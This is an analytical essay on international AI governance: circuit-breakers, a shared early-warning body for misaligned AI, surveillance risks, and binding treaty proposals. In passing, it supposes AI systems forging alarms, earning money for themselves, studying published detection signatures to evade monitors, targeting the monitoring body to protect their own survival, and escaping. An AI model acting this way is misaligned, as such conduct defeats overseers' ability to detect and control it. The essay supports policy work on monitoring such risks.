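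The drawback is that a false alarm would take effect everywhere at once. An attacker, or the AI system itself, might forge one to cut off a hospital or a rival's bank. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns. He also advises that a breaker should disconnect by default if someone tampers with it, which is sensible for a laboratory's test system but could be deadly for people who need an ambulance service that relies on the system.

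Automatic measures should therefore be small, expire unless officials renew them, and exempt essential services, and every government should be able to switch them off. Letting governments opt out weakens the promise to act together, since a state could withdraw when joint action is most needed. But a state would have little reason to withdraw over a one-day block on a few hundred addresses, compared with a measure that closed its largest data centre. Even with these limits, whoever writes the list of blocked addresses will have some influence over networks in every member state.

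## Whether a shared warning body becomes a central authority

A warning body that cannot give orders would still choose what to watch, control who sees the data, declare alarms and learn the secrets of companies and governments, and any of these powers could grow.

### Choosing what to watch

Analysts find more incidents where they look harder. Suppose AI systems misbehave 20 times in the United States and 20 times in China, and the body examines half of the American records but only a twentieth of the Chinese ones. It would find about ten American incidents and one Chinese one, so American AI would look ten times as dangerous. This could happen even if the analysts were unbiased, because American records were easier to get. Publishing how much the body had searched in each country would let readers correct for the difference.

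Funders could also influence the search. Bollinger and colleagues want charitable foundations to pay for most of their proposed monitoring body, which would keep it independent of AI companies. But the foundations interested in AI safety are mostly American, with some in Britain, and have their own assumptions about which risks matter. The proposal would therefore limit the share that any one funder or region could contribute, and would treat company money routed through a foundation as cautiously as direct company funding.

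The list of things to watch can grow as well. The fullest monitoring that Bollinger and colleagues describe would cover large training runs, computer clusters around the world, access to critical infrastructure, unusual market activity, and extremists who might use AI. Each item is there for a reason; odd trading, for example, might reveal an AI system earning money for itself. But a body that watches markets and extremists will collect information about many people who have nothing to do with misaligned AI, and police forces and tax offices will want to see it.

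Members could prevent this with a narrow mandate, such as a list of reportable events that only a large majority can extend. But Bollinger and colleagues expect political interest in the body to fade, and advise it to produce findings useful to people who are not worried about catastrophes. Following that advice would help the body survive but also tempt it to widen its work. The nuclear test monitors found a harmless second use for their stations in tsunami warnings, but financial records would be much easier to misuse than data from those stations.

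### Controlling the data

Whoever receives the data first can decide when others receive it. A warning body could delay a message to an unpopular member, or withhold data to win a concession, as the United States did with Ukraine in 2025.

The obvious safeguard is the test-ban treaty's rule of equal access, together with national centres that can redo the analysis. This is harder to apply to AI because an AI company's logs, unlike seismic recordings, may contain trade secrets, private conversations or working attack commands. One compromise would be to send every member the technical signs of an attack at the same time, and let a small team from several countries, including rivals, examine the full records. Governments that could not afford their own analysts could share a regional centre.

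Publishing the body's methods would help outsiders find its mistakes, but an AI system could also read them and learn what to avoid. Bollinger and colleagues would publish the general approach and restrict the detailed detection signatures to trusted specialists. This is sensible, but a government with no specialists in that group would have to accept the results without being able to check them. The body could give the signatures confidentially to analysis centres in rival states, so that at least one centre with a motive to find errors could check the body's work.

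### Declaring alarms

The head of the WHO can declare an emergency over the objections of the country where it began. An AI warning body with the same power could ruin a company's sales, or give a government an excuse to block foreign competitors, even if the alarm turned out to be false. It could also protect a powerful member by withholding a warning.

The shared body's silence would matter less if every government had the data and could raise its own alarm. The rules could make joint alarms quick to start but hard to prolong. For example, a duty officer might declare an alarm alone, but it would lapse after three days unless officials from several countries renewed it and published their reasons, including any dissent. This would stop one official from keeping an emergency going by doing nothing, though it would not prevent a false alarm.

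### Keeping other people's secrets

To do its job well, the body would have to learn which companies had weak safeguards and perhaps which ministries were running secret models. Spies and competitors would want that information.

A central copy also gives thieves a second place to steal each secret from. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year, and the body that holds copies of their records has the same chance. The yearly risk to any one company's secrets then rises from 2% to about 4%. A break-in at the body would also expose all ten companies at once.

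The best way to keep the body from becoming a central authority is to have it hold very little data. It could leave records with the companies and send them questions. Matching codes could have linked Hugging Face's stolen credentials to OpenAI's agents in a similar way. The body could also delete any data it collects after a fixed period. However, it could then miss patterns that become visible only over years, and companies that keep their own records can alter them.

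### A body that would neither regulate nor respond

The body that Bollinger and colleagues propose would keep a continuous record of what advanced AI agents are doing, look for unauthorised behaviour, and warn governments and others before the situation becomes irreversible. It would not regulate companies, handle incidents or serve as a security agency. They think an organisation that tried both to monitor and to respond might do neither well.

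Governments, AI security institutes, universities, charities and individual analysts could all contribute. One person might follow purchases of AI chips in company filings while another watched developer forums. Access to data that companies keep private would come through the national institutes. Britain's institute already tests leading models before release, but only because the companies agree.

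Bollinger and colleagues see several advantages in this design besides its independence. No great power could veto the body's work, as can happen at the United Nations. The body could also examine AI inside its contributors' own companies and ministries, which a national security agency may neglect because it looks mainly for foreign enemies.

They also acknowledge the body's weaknesses. It would have no legal right to the most revealing records, and they do not expect cloud companies to share these voluntarily. It would attract human attackers, and perhaps AI systems that identified it as a threat to their survival. It might also lose support once governments felt they had done something about the problem.

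The budget makes the security problem worse. Bollinger and colleagues suggest about $50 million for the first two or three years. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, notes that the British government committed £100 million over two years to its own institute in 2023. With less than half of that, the new body would have to hire analysts whom AI companies also want and protect itself from foreign intelligence services. It would be too small to threaten anyone's sovereignty, but it might be easier to steal from than the companies it monitored.

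### Why some people want enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument that warnings are not enough. His vulnerable world hypothesis, as *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* summarises it, is that if technology keeps advancing without safeguards, the means of causing a catastrophe will eventually reach people who want to cause one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful technologies, but a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

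He thinks the world is exposed because governments cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and nobody can reliably make governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Solving both problems would take extremely thorough surveillance and a world institution that states had to obey. Knowing about the danger would not be enough. During the Cold War, both superpowers understood that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of talks only partly reduced the risk.

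Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning before acting, because building such a system would take years and a new danger might leave only days or hours. He considers building it early and keeping it on standby, but admits that this could give a future tyrant a ready-made tool of control. In a passage quoted by a reader of the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he writes that the case for building it is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not conclude that governments should build it.

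Supporters of a binding AI treaty want enforcement for a more specific reason. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. A warning that arrived after someone had built it would be useless. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, has four main parts:

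- It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuing physical access.
- It prohibits some AI research and checks compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.
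- Members can respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and then by disrupting the project.

The ban on research shows how a monitoring power can grow even if nobody abuses it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to avoid this, because they consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

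*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier, less severe plan. It would leave low-risk AI free of international rules, license riskier systems, confine the most dangerous permitted ones to a joint international laboratory, and prohibit anything more dangerous until it could be made safe. A council would make the political decisions and an agency would monitor compliance.

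UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which a warning body could begin to provide before the framework is in place.

### Surveillance as the greater danger

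Critics of Bostrom's remedy doubt that the threat justifies it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we must assume technology will keep advancing. The point about motives is weaker for misaligned AI, which could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks the remedy as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". The reader who quoted Bostrom replied that this was unfair, since Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk.

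The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone could control surveillance than about whether it is dangerous. Some supporters of treaties share the concern. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that defences such as mass surveillance might themselves pose global risks.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, including the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. This is a serious argument for choosing a treaty over an unregulated race, but a weaker one for choosing a treaty over a limited warning body. Such a body would carry fewer of the treaty's dangers, but it would not stop the race.

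The critics' objection applies more strongly to a warning body that reads AI companies' logs than to one that monitors only data centres' electricity use. The logs can include people's medical questions, political opinions and unpublished work, while electricity use reveals almost nothing about individuals. Unfortunately, the logs are also much better evidence of what an AI system is doing.

### Preparing for the next crisis

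Wilkinson and colleagues start from what governments will accept. In March 2026 they considered binding international coordination on the most advanced AI close to impossible. The United States saw no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China could not let outsiders examine its models' weights and training. They think a crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than cooperation.

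Past crises suggest that the outcome depends on which institutions and plans already exist. After the 2008 financial crash, governments could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and they agreed on stricter rules for banks. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with the authority to act or a plan ready to use.

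They recommend drafting treaties in advance, setting up hotlines, building tools to shut down models, and giving national AI institutes formal emergency duties. They do not hope for a crisis, and they leave open what good AI governance would look like.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a small test of this view. It received worldwide attention, but by early December 2026 the main international results were the Paris Call, which has no deadlines, and an undefined channel between Washington and Beijing. The incident may have done too little harm to prompt more, or no institution may have been ready to use the opportunity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) rejects waiting for another such warning and calls for a ban now.

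Bollinger and colleagues likewise describe their body as a practice run for the stricter monitoring that more capable systems will need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that good ways of checking compliance could encourage states to reach an agreement. Even Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and openness. People who want a binding treaty and people who want only a warning body could therefore support the same first step. But someone who fears surveillance may oppose that step because its supporters openly hope it will lead to more.

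### How much access must be compulsory

Bollinger and colleagues think regulation is the only realistic long-term way to get access to cloud companies' private records. A purely voluntary body would therefore be weakest at obtaining these records, which is where governments most need its help.

If states compelled their own companies to report and passed the results to the shared body, that body would need no legal powers of its own. But a government could remove anything embarrassing first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that countries will not trust one another to enforce a treaty on themselves.

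How much access a shared body needs also depends on its purpose. A state can warn others about an escaped system without revealing where its data centres are, but inspectors can't prove that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model unless they know where the chips are and what they are used for. A ban requires more access because one secret project could defeat it, while a warning network can miss some incidents and still be useful. Much of the disagreement about access is therefore about whether the aim is to warn or to prohibit.

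### Powers that outlast the emergency

Scher and colleagues set no end date for their treaty. It would last until its members agreed that AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance what would trigger their domestic emergency powers, and to keep those powers under democratic control. Someone would still have to decide when to end the powers, because the triggers only determine when they start.

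Expiry dates help less than one might hope. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave American investigators wider access to business records until the end of 2005. It renewed the power several times, and the NSA secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after a leak exposed it, and let the power itself lapse in 2020. The leak did more to limit the programme than the original deadline did, because legislators can properly judge whether to renew a power only if they know how officials have used it.

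An expiry date can also end a useful arrangement. The agreement to build a joint missile-warning centre in Moscow expired before the centre opened. It would make sense for a warning body's exceptional powers, such as access to private logs during an alarm, to expire quickly, while the ordinary exchange of data continues until members choose to end it.

### Watching the strongest states

If an AI arrangement exempted the United States and China, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, it would mostly monitor countries where there was little misaligned AI to detect.

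Scher and colleagues propose that the two powers inspect each other, serve as the first members of the council governing the treaty, and be able to press other countries to join. This may be the only arrangement both powers would accept, but it would give all other countries duties without an equal say. Wilkinson and colleagues found the same problem in the period after 2008, when poorer countries had little influence over financial rules that affected them. Guterres has said that the UN's scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Having the same evidence would help weaker states argue their case, but it would not give them a vote.

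Either power could also refuse inspectors or leave, as the United States left the WHO. The open-source approach has an advantage here because analysts do not need permission from Washington or Beijing to read company filings, study satellite images or collect public transcripts. They could monitor the strongest states in the same way as any other state, but would learn less about the systems those states tried to hide.
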